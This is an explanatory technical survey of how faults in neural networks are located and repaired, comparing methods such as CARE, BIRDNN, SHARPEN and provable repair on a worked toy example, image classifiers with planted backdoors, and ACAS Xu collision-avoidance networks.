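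Changing either weight would work. Lowering the x1-to-h2 weight from 1 to 0.5 reduces h2 to zero on (2, 1), which corrects the label and leaves the labels of both passing inputs unchanged. But the earlier edit to 0.88 also corrected the label, so matching the pattern takes a larger change than meeting the specification, because the pattern requires the neuron to be fully off.

The patterns are also incomplete, since in the experiments the chosen ones covered on average between 1,013 and 2,502 of about 6,000 inputs per label, depending on the task. Many correctly classified inputs did not match the pattern for their label, so a mismatch on a failing input may be unrelated to the error. Usman and colleagues also construct an example in which a misclassified input has exactly the same on/off states as a correctly classified input from the same class. Comparing the states then identifies no suspicious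 neuron, so they have to repair the last layer instead.

NNrepair was tested on MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks for its ability to raise overall accuracy, resist adversarial images (images with small changes designed to cause errors), and remove a backdoor. The backdoor made the MNIST network answer "7" whenever an image contained a small white square, which had been added to some of the training images. For each label, a solver adjusted the selected weights to produce a separate repaired network, and the method combined these networks or their answers.

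The repairs based on patterns had small effects. They drew on a shortlist of 1 to 10 neurons in the layer before the output, and the best of them raised one MNIST network's overall accuracy from 96.34% to 96.54%. On images with the backdoor, accuracy rose by 1.81 percentage points from 10.38%. Usman and colleagues report a much larger gain of 45.56 points on the same backdoor images from repairing the last layer, where the method uses the defect score but no patterns. That repair lowered accuracy on normal images by 3.11 points, compared with 0.01 for the pattern-based repair.

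This means that the most impressive result is not evidence for localization by patterns. It doesn't show that the method selects the wrong neurons either, because the two repairs also differed in layer, number of inputs and solver constraints.

### Measuring the size of the difference

Counting on/off states discards most of the information in an activation. Liang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Repairing Deep Neural Networks Based on Behavior Imitation*, compare the activations themselves. Their method, BIRDNN, pairs every failing input with every passing input and computes a responsibility score for each neuron:

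responsibility = sum over all pairs of |activation on the failing input - activation on the passing input|

The search may change only the weights of the neurons with the highest scores, on the reasoning that these neurons would have to change most to match the network's correct behaviour. In the example, h1 is 3 on every input, so its responsibility is 0. For h2, the two pairs give |1 - 0| + |1 - 3| = 3, so h2 again ranks first.

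Computing responsibility requires no threshold, but the result depends on the scale of the activations. Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten doesn't change a ReLU network's outputs, yet it makes the neuron's responsibility ten times as large. Responsibility also rises when a neuron's activation varies a lot among the passing inputs, as h2's does between 0 and 3. A neuron may therefore look responsible for errors only because it separates two labels well.

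Comparing all pairs is slow, so Liang and colleagues also give a faster formula:

responsibility = |sum of activations on failing inputs - sum of activations on passing inputs|

Taking the difference between the groups' summed activations works only if the groups are the same size. In the example, with one failing and two passing inputs, it gives |3 - 6| = 3 for h1 and |1 - 3| = 2 for h2, which reverses the ranking. Even with equal groups, high and low activations can cancel out in the sums, but not in the pairwise version.

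Liang and colleagues avoided the problem of group size by sampling 10,000 failing and 10,000 passing inputs. They worked with ACAS Xu, a set of small networks that recommend turns to help unmanned aircraft avoid collisions. Its safety rules cover whole regions of inputs, which made it possible to generate so many samples. In three of these networks, they selected ten neurons and changed their weights with particle swarm optimization. The repaired networks satisfied the safety rules on all the failing inputs in a separate test sample and did no worse on the passing ones.

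BIRDNN's advantage over CARE, a method that locates neurons by intervening on them, was mainly speed. CARE repaired between 99.35% and 100% of the failing test inputs in the same networks, but took 36 to 41 seconds to locate the neurons, while BIRDNN took less than a tenth of a second.

Another experiment by Liang and colleagues makes it harder to credit the success to finding particular neurons. In one of the networks, they restricted the selection to a single layer at a time, and the search repaired at least 99.96% of the failing inputs without loss for each of the six layers. If the error can be removed equally well from every layer, a successful repair is weak evidence of where the error came from. The comparison with CARE also doesn't include ten randomly selected neurons, which would show how much the ranking contributed.

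### Following relevance through several layers

The scores so far treat each neuron separately, whereas an error may pass through a chain of neurons in successive layers. Hashemifar and colleagues try to find such chains with a method called NP-SBFL. It starts with layer-wise relevance propagation, a technique for explaining a network's answer by dividing the winning score among the neurons that produced it. The division proceeds backwards from the output, one layer at a time:

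relevance of a neuron = sum over neurons in the next layer of (its contribution to that neuron / all contributions to that neuron) × relevance of that neuron

A contribution is an activation times a weight, as in Arachne's forward impact. On the failing input (2, 1), A wins with a score of 2.8. The contributions to this score, 0.3 from h1 and 2.5 from h2, are the neurons' relevances. Dividing these relevances between the inputs gives 5.2 for x1 and -2.4 for x2, which also add up to 2.8.

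NP-SBFL then proceeds as follows:

1. In each layer, find the smallest group of neurons whose relevance adds up to more than a fixed share of the winning score. Hashemifar and colleagues use 70%. These are the critical neurons for that input.
2. Count how often the critical neurons are active on failing and passing inputs.
3. Score the neurons with Tarantula, Ochiai or a similar formula called Barinel.
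4. Take the highest-scoring neurons in each layer and link them into a path.

In the example, 70% of 2.8 is 1.96, so only h2 is critical for the failing input. The neuron h1 is as active on that input as on the passing ones, but the failing input no longer counts against it. This improves on simple counting, which cannot distinguish a neuron that determines the answer from one that is merely active.

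Hashemifar and colleagues used an evaluation similar to DeepFault's, on networks of the same six designs. They altered correctly classified images to activate the suspicious paths, then checked whether the network misclassified them. They report a fault detection rate of 96.75% for their best version, compared with 89.90% for DeepFault. Neither study repaired a network.

Most of the advantage seems to come from the method of altering the images. The best version uses a new procedure that activates the path layer by layer while keeping the earlier layers active. With the same kind of path but ordinary gradient ascent, which DeepFault uses, the best rate was 60.61%, well below DeepFault's. The new procedure also changed the MNIST images 1.4 to 2.2 times as much in total as DeepFault did. A larger change makes a misclassification more likely whichever neurons the method selects.

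### Association and effect

A neuron's activity can be associated with the network's errors even when the neuron pushes the output toward the correct label. Suppose the example network had a third neuron, h3, with the same incoming weights as h2 but only one outgoing connection, a weight of 0.3 to B. On the failing input, h3 would raise the score of B, the correct label, from 2.3 to 2.6, still below A's 2.8. Both passing inputs would keep their labels.

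h3 is active on exactly the same inputs as h2, and to the same degree, so it would have the same Tarantula and Ochiai scores and the same responsibility. But switching h2 off would correct the answer, while switching h3 off would widen the gap between A and B from 0.2 to 0.5. Activation patterns would not distinguish the two neurons either, because both are off on the passing input with the label B.

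Path analysis would exclude h3 because it contributes nothing to the winning score for A. But excluding neurons on this basis can rule out a useful repair. Raising the h3-to-B weight from 0.3 to 0.6 would correct the error without changing the label of either passing input.

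## What do causal interventions and Shapley values add?

Counting activations could not distinguish h2 from the hypothetical h3, although only h2 pushed the example network towards the wrong answer. A more direct test is to force a neuron to a chosen value, recompute the layers after it and see what happens to the answer. On the failing input (2, 1), forcing h2 to 0 lowers A's score from 2.8 to 0.3 and B's from 2.3 to 2.1, which corrects the answer. Forcing h1 to 0 instead lowers A's score to 2.5 and B's to 0.2, so the answer stays wrong and A's lead grows from 0.5 to 2.3.

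### A network as a causal model

Sun, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Causality-Based Neural Network Repair*, built CARE around this kind of test. They treat the network as a structural causal model, a set of variables, each computed from its direct causes by its own function. In their example, age influences both whether patients take a medicine and how quickly they recover, so a difference in recovery between those who take it and those who don't may be partly due to age. An intervention, written do(medicine = 1), sets the variable directly, whatever the patient's age. The average causal effect is the expected recovery under do(medicine = 1) minus the expected recovery under do(medicine = 0).

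In a causal model of a network, the variables are the neurons, and the weights and activation functions determine how each layer depends on the one before. *Neural Network Attributions* (Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues, 2019) used such a model to measure how a network's inputs affect its output, and CARE extends the idea to hidden neurons. Unlike medical researchers, who often have to infer causes from incomplete data, anyone with a copy of a network can see all its connections and carry out interventions. For instance, do(h3 = 0) switches h3 off without affecting h2.

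### How CARE scores a neuron

CARE defines the causal attribution of a neuron x to a defect as:

causal attribution = E[y | do(x = β)]

Here y is a measure of the defect, β is the forced value, and E is the average over inputs. To estimate this average, CARE samples inputs, holds the neuron at β for all of them and averages y. Subtracting the unmodified network's average defect would give the change in the defect, but it wouldn't affect the ranking because it would lower every neuron's score by the same amount.

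The measure y depends on the task:

- **Unfairness:** the difference between the network's outputs for two people who differ only in a protected characteristic, such as gender.
- **Backdoors:** the network's output for the label that the attacker wants.
- **Safety rules:** the network's output for the desirable answer. A high value is a good sign here, whereas a high value for unfairness or for the attacker's label is a bad one.

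CARE calculates the score for every hidden neuron, sorts the neurons and uses a search program to change the weights of the top 10%. In the paper's running example, the network has 139 neurons and predicts from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The probability of a favourable prediction differed by 1.30 percentage points between women and men, and the team set a limit of 1 point, which they say is probably too strict for real use. Localization used 12,400 samples and took 120 seconds, half of the total repair time. A few neurons stood out, including the 11th in the third hidden layer and the third in the fifth hidden layer. The top 10% was 13 neurons, so it probably included some that did not stand out.

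CARE tests one hidden neuron at a time, so the number of tests grows in proportion to the number of hidden neurons. Each test runs the network on a sample of inputs, which takes longer in a larger network, so the total time can grow faster than the number of neurons.

### The choice of forced value

Sun and colleagues give no rule for choosing β, and the choice can change the ranking. If y in the example is A's lead over B on the failing input, the network answers correctly when y is negative.

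| Forced value β | A's lead with h1 = β | A's lead with h2 = β |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3 | -1.8 |
| 1 | 1.7 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 5.1 |
| 4 | -0.1 | 7.4 |

If β is 0, h1 has the higher score, although h2 is the neuron whose removal corrects the error. If β is 3, h2 has the higher score. The forced value therefore determines which end of the sorted list contains the suspicious neurons. In the table, forcing h1 to 4 also corrects the failing input without changing the labels of the two passing inputs. A test at 0 would miss this repair.

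Some forced values also put the network in a state that no real input could produce. If x1 and x2 cannot be negative, as with pixel brightness, then h1 is never smaller than h2, because x1 + x2 is at least as large as x1 - x2. Forcing h1 to 0 while h2 stays at 1 therefore tests the output layer on an impossible combination. Forcing h2 to 0 produces the same activations as the passing input (1, 2), so that result is better evidence of how the network would behave in use.

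*Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) replaces a component's output with its mean over a set of images instead of with zero. This keeps the average signal that the layer passes on unchanged. But the mean can also be unrealistic, and it can reverse the diagnosis. The mean of h2 over the three example inputs is 1.33, but h2 doesn't take that value on any of them. Setting it to 1.33 on the failing input raises A's lead from 0.5 to 1.27, which makes h2 look as if it was reducing the error. Another option is to copy the activation from a run on a different input, as causal tracing does in language models.

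### Interventions compared with gradients

Sun and colleagues argue that gradients are less suitable for repair because they reflect statistical correlations instead of causes. In the example, however, neuron gradients and forcing neurons to 0 both identify h2. The derivative of A's lead with respect to a neuron's activation is -0.6 for h1 and 2.3 for h2. The two methods seem to disagree when the gradients are taken for the last-layer weights, since the two weights leading out of h1 then rank first, but that compares weights with neurons.

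A gradient also measures the effect of an intervention, though a very small one, rather than a correlation. CARE's results can differ because forcing a neuron to a set value changes it more. For example, if a neuron in a later layer is off, a small change to an earlier neuron may have no effect, while a large change can switch the later neuron on.

The two approaches are close enough that one can approximate the other. *BDefects4NN* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2024) estimates the effect of setting a neuron to zero by multiplying the neuron's activation by the derivative of the output with respect to that activation. One backward pass provides the estimates for all the neurons. For h2, the estimate is 1 × 2.3 = 2.3, which is exactly how much A's lead falls when h2 is set to zero, because the lead depends linearly on h2. In deeper networks the estimate is only approximate.

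### Neurons that act together

An error may not depend on any one neuron. In *Causality-Driven Neural Network Repair*, a short paper on the challenges of causal repair, Vares and Johnson (2025) attribute wrong predictions to a combination of the network's structure, its input data and the interactions among its neurons. They conclude that assigning responsibility to specific components is very hard.

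Backup neurons are a simple case. Suppose the example network had an exact copy of h2, with the same incoming and outgoing weights. On the failing input, A would score 5.3 and B 2.5. Forcing either copy to 0 would leave A ahead by 0.5, and only forcing both to 0 would correct the answer. If y records only whether the answer is wrong, forcing just one copy to 0 has no effect on y.

CARE's measures for backdoors and safety rules reduce this problem because they use the size of the output. With softmax, the probability of A is 0.94 with both copies active, 0.62 with one and 0.14 with neither. Turning off one copy at a time therefore shows an effect of 0.32 for each, but turning off both lowers the probability by 0.80.

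Shapley values are a way of dividing a combined effect among its contributors. They come from game theory, where they divide a group's reward among the players. For a network, imagine starting with all the neurons switched off and adding them one at a time in a random order. A neuron's Shapley value is the average change that it causes when it joins, over all possible orders. Ghorbani and Zou use the equivalent formula:

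Shapley value of neuron i = (1/n) × sum over sets S without i of (V(S and i) - V(S)) / C(n - 1, |S|)

V(S) is the chosen measure when only the neurons in S are active, n is the number of neurons, and C(n - 1, |S|) is the number of sets without i that have the same size as S. If h1 stays active, activating one copy of h2 raises the probability of A by 0.48, and activating the other raises it by a further 0.32. Each copy is activated first in half of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of 0.40, and the two values sum to 0.80.

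The Shapley formula is the only one that satisfies three conditions: neurons that never change the measure get zero, interchangeable neurons get equal values, and if the measure is the sum of two others, each neuron's value is the sum of its values under those two. These conditions do not guarantee that the values are useful for repair. Ghorbani and Zou describe two neurons that help performance if both are present or both absent, and harm it if only one is present. If performance is 1 in the good cases and 0 in the bad ones, either neuron lowers it by 1 when added first and raises it by 1 when added second, so both have a Shapley value of zero. But removing one of them from the complete network would reduce performance from 1 to 0. The Shapley value does not reflect this because it averages over many partial networks that nobody will use, while a repair starts from the complete one.

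### Shapley values in large networks

Ghorbani and Zou applied the method to convolutional networks, which process images by applying small sets of weights, called filters, at every position. Inception-v3, which classifies ImageNet photographs, has 17,216 filters. Removing the ten with the highest Shapley values reduced its accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20 reduced it to 8%. Removing 20 random filters had no effect. Shapley values also identified the filters needed for four individual classes better than removing one filter at a time did.

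Ghorbani and Zou used the same scores for repair. One network that classified faces by gender was right for only 54.7% of Black women. After they removed the filters with the most negative contributions to accuracy on a demographically balanced set of faces, this rose to 81.9%. Accuracy on the whole balanced set rose from 84.9% to 91.7%, and accuracy on the original data set fell slightly. In another test, removing 16 filters from Inception-v3 reduced the success rate of an adversarial attack from nearly 100% to 0.1%, but accuracy on normal images fell from 74% to 67%. They acknowledge that an attacker who knew about the change could design a new attack.

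Redundancy also affected these scores. Ghorbani and Zou trained a second version of the face classifier with dropout, which switches off random filters during training so that the network depends less on any one of them. Its Shapley values were closer to zero, and removing its highest-scoring filters did less damage than in the first version, but removing the top 30 still destroyed its performance.

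Shapley values cannot be calculated exactly for networks of this size because the number of sets doubles with each additional neuron. Ghorbani and Zou therefore sample random orders, skip partial networks that are too small to work, and concentrate on filters near the cutoff for selection. On the face classifier, ordinary sampling needed about 100,000 samples per filter. Concentrating on the uncertain filters reduced this to fewer than 10,000 for most of them.

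### SHARPEN's two stages

SHARPEN, the method in *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026), uses a faster approximation called Deep SHAP. Deep SHAP compares the network's activations on an input with those on reference inputs, then passes the difference in the output backwards through the layers. In the example, A's score is 2.5 higher on the failing input (2, 1) than on the reference (1, 2). Deep SHAP attributes all of this difference to h2, because h1 is 3 on both inputs.

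Deep SHAP continues past a ReLU neuron by treating it as a straight line between its values at the two inputs. The sum inside h2 goes from -1 to 1 and its activation from 0 to 1, so the line has a slope of 0.5, whereas the gradient at the failing input is 1. With these straight lines, Deep SHAP needs only one backward pass, but its result is approximate. The result also depends on the reference. If the reference were (3, 0), h2's attribution to A would be -5.

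SHARPEN's localization for backdoors takes the faulty network and a clean copy from before the attack:

1. Choose the layers to examine and run Deep SHAP on both networks, using the same input with the backdoor trigger and the same output label.
2. Score each layer by the average absolute difference between the two networks' attributions, and keep the layers with the highest scores.
3. Score each neuron in those layers by the absolute difference between its two attributions, and keep a fixed number from each layer.
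4. Pass the weights of these neurons or filters to an evolutionary search program. In a filter, SHARPEN can narrow the choice to the weights with the largest products of weight and input, which resembles Arachne's forward impact.

Sun, Chen and colleagues illustrate this with VGG16, a large image classifier. The last two fully connected layers had the highest scores, and they also selected two convolutional layers near the end of the network. The scoring formula may favour fully connected layers. Deep SHAP's attributions add up to about the same total in every layer, so averaging them tends to give lower scores to layers with more activations. In a standard VGG16, the late convolutional layers have about 100,000 activations each, compared with 4,096 in a large fully connected layer.

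### What the clean copy makes possible

The fault in the example network could have come from a rise in the h2-to-A weight from 1.9 or a fall in the h1-to-B weight from 0.9. Arachne could not distinguish these cases, but a clean copy can help. Attributing A's lead to the neurons, with zero activations as the reference, gives -1.8 for h1 and 2.3 for h2 in the faulty network. In the clean copy, the values are -1.8 and 1.7 in the first case, and -2.4 and 2.3 in the second. The difference between the two networks is 0.6 for the altered neuron and zero for the other, so we can identify which of the two weights changed.

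Comparing the weights directly would also work in this small example. It would be less informative in SHARPEN's experiments, where the attack trained the network for ten more rounds on partly poisoned data and could have changed many weights slightly. Attributions help show which of those changes matter for an image with the trigger.

In practice, people who suspect a backdoor often have no clean copy of the network, for example because they downloaded it from someone else. If they do have one, they could usually use it instead of repairing the suspect one. QNNRepair also relies on an original network, but this is more reasonable because the full-precision original may be too large for the device.

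SHARPEN also repairs unfairness and vulnerability to adversarial images, but networks with these faults usually have no earlier clean version to compare against. Sun, Chen and colleagues describe the general method as a contrast between inputs that violate the required property and harmless ones, which would need only the faulty network. However, their scoring formulas and algorithm compare two networks, and they do not say what replaces the clean copy in these tasks. The obvious solution would be to compare one network's attributions on the two kinds of input. This would resemble BIRDNN's responsibility score, with attributions instead of activations, but it would no longer show which weights somebody had altered.

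### Locating times

Sun, Chen and colleagues timed SHARPEN against other methods, including I-REPAIR and INNER, on networks with backdoors. *Interpretability Based Neural Network Repair* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) introduced INNER, which uses model probes to estimate each neuron's contribution to the unwanted behaviour. A probe is usually a small classifier that tries to predict something from a network's activations, so a successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that later layers use it. Chen, Zhou and colleagues report that other repair methods performed better when they reused the neurons INNER had found.

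| Method | VGG13, CIFAR-10 | ResNet18, traffic signs | VGG16, ImageNet10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARE | 43 s | 46 s | 34,324 s |
| I-REPAIR | 4 s | 20 s | 1,196 s |
| INNER | 226 s | 315 s | 389 s |
| SHARPEN | 7.55 s | 4.27 s | 12.32 s |

On VGG16, CARE took about nine and a half hours to locate the neurons, and SHARPEN took 12 seconds. ImageNet10 contains much larger images than CIFAR-10, so a convolutional network produces more activations and each run takes longer. Both effects slow one-at-a-time testing, whereas Deep SHAP covers a whole layer in one backward pass. CARE's time also depends on which layers the user includes. CARE's original evaluation covered only the fully connected layers of its convolutional networks, and localization took 80 seconds in one network and 108 in another. SHARPEN's times apply only when the clean copy already exists.

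### Freezing the neurons instead of changing their weights

If forcing a neuron to a fixed value removes an error, the simplest repair is to keep the neuron at that value. IDNN, a method from 2024, searches for a small set of neurons that it can freeze to eliminate the unwanted behaviour without adjusting any weights. *Causal Analysis for Robust Interpretability of Neural Networks* (2023) describes a related technique, which measures neurons' contributions to a class by intervening on the connecting weights, then masks filters that harm predictions for that class. The masking applies only while the network is running and corrected some wrong predictions on MNIST and ImageNet.

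Freezing the neuron with the clearest effect on the error does not always repair the network. In the example, h1 is 3 on all three inputs, so only h2 distinguishes between them. Freezing h2 at any value would make the network give the same answer to all three, but their correct labels differ. Freezing h1 at 4 does work, although h1 looked harmless when it was forced to 0. A method that freezes neurons therefore has to test the effect on passing inputs too, and may need to select different neurons from a method that changes weights.

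### Tests on planted backdoors

Vares and Johnson list the amount of computation required, the trade-off between repair and accuracy, and the lack of standard benchmarks among the main obstacles to causal repair. For backdoors, Xiao and colleagues have built a benchmark in which the location of the fault is known. They selected sets of neurons, ranging from one or two per layer to 20% of each layer, and planted backdoors in them using four kinds of attack. They then forced all the neurons in a set to zero and kept the network only if this lowered the attack's success rate by more than 50 percentage points.

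This left 1,654 networks out of 2,640 attempts. Some of the other attacks may have failed to create a working backdoor. But in three of the four kinds of attack, training also changed the final classification layer, so the backdoor could have depended partly on weights outside the selected set. Even when experimenters choose which neurons to plant a fault in, they cannot assume that the behaviour depends mainly on those neurons.

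Xiao and colleagues tested six ways of locating the planted neurons, four from research on backdoor defence and two from software engineering. They measured the overlap between the selected neurons and the true ones, giving more weight to neurons that contributed more to the backdoor. The average score was 17.64%, on a scale where a perfect selection scores 100% and both missed and wrongly selected neurons lower the score.

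## How is a fault located when a specification covers a whole region of inputs?

The scores described so far are all computed from a list of inputs, but a specification for a region does not provide one. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) gives the example of a collision-avoidance network that must never output a command to turn an aircraft towards an attacker within a certain distance. The attacker can be in infinitely many positions within that distance, so the network may fail on infinitely many inputs.

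Correcting a whole region can also require a larger change than correcting one input inside it. The earlier rule requires the example network to answer B whenever x1 is between 1.9 and 2.1 and x2 is between 0.9 and 1.1. B's lead over A in this region is 2.9 x2 - 1.7 x1. Its highest value is -0.04, at (1.9, 1.1), so the network gets every input in the region wrong. Lowering the h2-to-A weight from 2.5 to 1.9 corrects the central input, (2, 1), but A still leads by 0.24 at (2.1, 0.9). The weight has to fall below 1.7 to satisfy the rule everywhere in the region.

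A localization method therefore has to represent the region with something finite, such as a random sample of its inputs, the corners of the network's linear regions, or bounds that a verifier computes for all the inputs at once.

### Scoring a sample of violations

CARE and BIRDNN draw random inputs, check which of them break the rule, and use the results to score the neurons, CARE with interventions and BIRDNN with differences in activation. Sun and colleagues write that networks in safety-critical systems must satisfy all their safety rules strictly, but they count a network as free of violations if the violation rate, the share of a set of inputs that break the rule, is below a chosen threshold.

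BIRDNN also needs passing inputs, which Liang and colleagues sample from the same parts of the input space as the violations. If every input there fails, as in the region around (2, 1), they extend the region slightly in all directions until it contains some passing inputs. In the example, extending it by 0.01 is enough, because the region then includes (1.89, 1.11), where B leads by 0.006.

The CARE and BIRDNN teams both tested their methods on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks. Each network takes five numbers describing an encounter between aircraft and scores five possible manoeuvres. There are ten safety rules, and 35 of the networks break at least one. The teams chose the same three networks, each of which broke a different rule. Both methods removed all or nearly all of the sampled violations, and neither introduced violations on the sampled inputs that had been correct.

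BIRDNN's whole repair took about 16 or 17 seconds per network, compared with 198 to 370 seconds for CARE. Liang and colleagues also varied how many neurons the search could change within a single layer of one network, N2,9. Five neurons were enough in every layer, but one or three were too few in some layers, particularly the fourth and the last.

Sun and colleagues compared CARE's localization with three alternatives: choosing the same number of neurons by gradient, choosing that number at random, and letting the search change every weight within the same time limit. The table shows the share of sampled violations that each version removed.

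| Network | CARE | Gradient | Random | All weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N2,9 | 99.35% | 0.04% | 2.07% | 57.07% |
| N3,3 | 100% | 92.50% | 64.40% | 74.85% |
| N1,9 | 99.99% | 14.46% | 6.63% | 90.66% |

Some of these figures do not match the paper's text. For example, the text gives an average of 36.6% for random neurons, but the three values in the table average 24.4%. Sun and colleagues mention correcting a sampling error for N1,9, so some of the text may predate the correction. CARE has the best result in either version.

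BIRDNN could repair the network N2,9 from any of its six layers. Evidently, many different selections of neurons can work, but a random selection of about 30 neurons barely helped CARE's search.

A narrower rule shows what a sample can miss. Suppose the example network must answer B on the segment where x1 + x2 = 3 and x1 runs from 1.5 to 2. On this segment h1 is always 3 and h2 is 2 x1 - 3, which gives:

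B's lead over A = 1.8 - 2.3 × (2 x1 - 3)

The lead falls from 1.8 at x1 = 1.5 to -0.5 at x1 = 2. It reaches zero near x1 = 1.89, so the network breaks the rule on about 22% of the segment. If a repair lowered the h2-to-A weight from 2.5 to 2.01, the network would still break the rule, but only on the last 0.6% of the segment. A random sample of 100 inputs would miss that part 57% of the time.

Liang and colleagues acknowledge that BIRDNN's guarantee is only probabilistic. They estimate the share of inputs that satisfy the rule after a repair as:

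share satisfied = q × (1 - v) + (1 - q) × u

Here q is the share of inputs that passed before the repair, u is the share of failing inputs that the repair corrected, and v is the share of passing inputs that it broke. With the weight at 2.01, the formula gives 99.4% for the segment. Larger samples make the estimate more precise but cannot turn it into a proof. Even if 10,000 independent random inputs contain no violations, the true violation rate could plausibly be as high as 0.03%.

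### Checking the corners of linear regions

Checking the two ends of the segment would have revealed the remaining violation, because B's lead at x1 = 2 is -0.01. The ends are sufficient because the network computes a single linear function on the segment, so B's lead changes at a constant rate and is lowest at one end.

A linear region is a set of inputs on which a ReLU network computes one fixed linear function. The function can change where a neuron switches on or off, as h2 does at x1 = 1.5. If the rule covered x1 from 1 to 2, the segment would contain two linear regions, and we would also have to check the point where they meet.

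Sotoudeh and Thakur use this property to reduce a rule about infinitely many inputs to a finite list:

1. Divide the region in the specification into the network's linear regions.
2. List the corners of each linear region, which they call key points.
3. Find the smallest change to one layer's weights that gives a permitted output at every corner.

The region must be a polytope, a shape with flat sides such as a segment, a polygon or a box. In the example, the corner (1.5, 1.5) places no limit on the h2-to-A weight because h2 is zero there. The corner (2, 1) requires the weight to be below 2. Lowering it to 1.9 therefore satisfies the rule on the whole segment, and two calculations are enough to prove it.

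Repairs to earlier layers are more complicated because they can move the boundaries between linear regions. For example, changing h2 to ReLU(x1 - 1.3 x2) moves the point where h2 switches on from x1 = 1.5 to about 1.70. The list of original corners is then incomplete.

To avoid this, Sotoudeh and Thakur keep two copies of the weights. A fixed copy determines which neurons are on, and the repair changes the other copy, which determines their values. In the example, h2 then stays on throughout the segment and takes the value x1 - 1.3 x2, even where this is negative. B's lead falls in a straight line from 2.84 just after x1 = 1.5 to 0.19 at x1 = 2, so checking the ends is enough again. The output may now jump at a boundary, so the method checks a shared corner separately for each region that meets there.

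If the method returns a network, that network satisfies the rule for every input in the region, and the change to the chosen layer is the smallest possible. If it finds no solution, no change to that layer alone would satisfy the rule in the two-copy design. The method does not rank neurons, and the user has to choose the layer.

The corners could still supply failing and passing inputs for a separate localization method. In the example, (2, 1) fails and (1.5, 1.5) passes, so Arachne or BIRDNN could compute its scores from these two points. But corners are not a representative sample. Half of them fail here, compared with 22% of the segment. A part of the region with many small linear regions would also disproportionately influence the scores.

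The main obstacle is the number of linear regions, which Sotoudeh and Thakur expect to grow roughly as the number of neurons raised to the power of the input region's dimension. For an ACAS Xu network, which has 305 neurons, this suggests hundreds of linear regions along a line, about 93,000 on a flat slice and 2.6 trillion in the full five-dimensional input space. These figures are only orders of magnitude because the formula leaves out a constant factor. Sotoudeh and Thakur compute the linear regions only for one- and two-dimensional shapes.

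Tests on ACAS Xu show this difficulty. When Liang and colleagues applied Sotoudeh and Thakur's tool, PRDNN, to N2,9, it repaired the output layer but hung on each of the other five. Sun and colleagues got it to produce repairs for all three networks after moving to a machine with more disk space. Those repairs removed 97.4% of the sampled violations on average, compared with 99.6% for CARE. A repair with a proof should leave no violations in the region the proof covers, so the proofs probably covered only slices of the five-dimensional regions from which the test inputs came.

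The repaired network also no longer has a standard architecture, because it has two copies of the weights. Tao, Nawas and colleagues (2023), in *Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, developed a method that keeps the original architecture. They report that it is faster than PRDNN, works on larger problems and generalizes better.

### Bounding a neuron's effect with a verifier

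Verifiers can avoid listing every linear region by using approximations that are certain to contain the network's true behaviour, commonly linear relaxation. If the sum inside a ReLU neuron can range from a negative number l to a positive number u, the neuron may be on or off, so the verifier replaces its bent activation function with two straight lines, one above and one below. The upper line joins the function's value at l, which is zero, to its value at u, which is u. Passing such bounds through all the layers gives a lower limit on the correct label's lead for the whole region. If the limit is positive, the network satisfies the rule. If it is negative, there may be a real violation, or the approximation may be too loose.

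Suppose the rule for the example network covers x1 from 1 to 2, still with x1 + x2 = 3. The sum inside h2 then runs from -1 to 1, and the upper line gives h2 ≤ x1 - 1. B's lead is therefore at least 1.8 - 2.3 × (x1 - 1), which falls to -0.5 at x1 = 2. In this case the violation is real, because the network outputs A at (2, 1).

In *VeRe*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2024) use linear relaxation to locate faults. They argue that localization based on gradients or causal analysis depends too heavily on the available failing inputs and on rules of thumb for choosing layers and neurons. VeRe uses the relaxation to calculate each neuron's "repair significance" symbolically, with formulas instead of only the activations from individual runs. It then optimizes the parameters of the neurons it identifies as problematic.

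A simplified calculation, which is not VeRe's own formula, shows how bounds can rank neurons for a whole region. On the segment with x1 from 1 to 2, the guaranteed lead for B is -0.5. Fixing h2 at 0 raises it to 1.8, while fixing h1 at 0 lowers it to -2.3. h2 therefore looks like the better neuron to repair. This is similar to one of CARE's interventions, but the result holds for every input on the segment, not just for a sample.

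Some of the problems with interventions remain. The ranking still depends on the value a neuron is fixed at. For example, fixing h1 at 4 would raise the guaranteed lead to 0.1, which would also satisfy the rule. The bound also ignores inputs outside the region.

Ma and colleagues tested VeRe on 36 repair tasks involving safety rules and report that it succeeded on all of them, with an average generalization of 99.87%. Generalization usually means the share of unseen failing inputs that a repair corrects. If it means that here, some violations remained, so a repair could count as a success without being proven for the whole region. In the backdoor tests, VeRe reduced the average success rate of the attacks from 98.47% to 0.38%, while the networks' normal performance fell by 0.9% on average. These results reflect both the choice of neurons and the optimization, so they do not show how much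 the verifier's bounds contributed.

Verifiers can also attribute a failed proof to particular neurons. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) starts from an input at which the approximate network breaks the rule. If the real network satisfies the rule at that input, the approximation caused the violation. The method uses a score to find neurons whose approximation errors at that input contribute to the false violation. The verifier then selects one of these neurons and considers the cases where it is on and off separately. The neuron's activation function is a straight line in each case, so its approximation error disappears.

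In the paper's example, two neurons have equal influence on the output. The sum inside the first can range from -2 to 18, and the sum inside the second from -4 to 4. At the input where the proof fails, the sums are 8 and 0. The upper lines give activations of 9 and 2, while the true activations are 8 and 0, so the second neuron has twice the error and is the better one to split. A simple rule that picks the widest range would split the first neuron instead.

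In experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, this approach reduced the number of cases the verifier had to check and the time verification took. Li and colleagues present it as a way to speed up verification, not to guide repair. A neuron with a high score may be working correctly, since the score measures an error in the verifier's approximation of the network.

### Proving that the repair worked

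A localization score can use bounds that hold for a whole region of inputs, but those bounds no longer apply once the repair changes the network's weights. A guarantee for the repaired network has to come from the way the repair calculates the new weights or from verifying the network afterwards.

In Sotoudeh and Thakur's method, the repair itself provides the guarantee, because the new weights must satisfy the requirements at every corner. The same is true of PREPARED, the method in *Provable Editing of Deep Neural Networks Using Parametric Linear Relaxation*, which looks for a small change to the weights that keeps the outputs for an entire input polytope within a permitted set.

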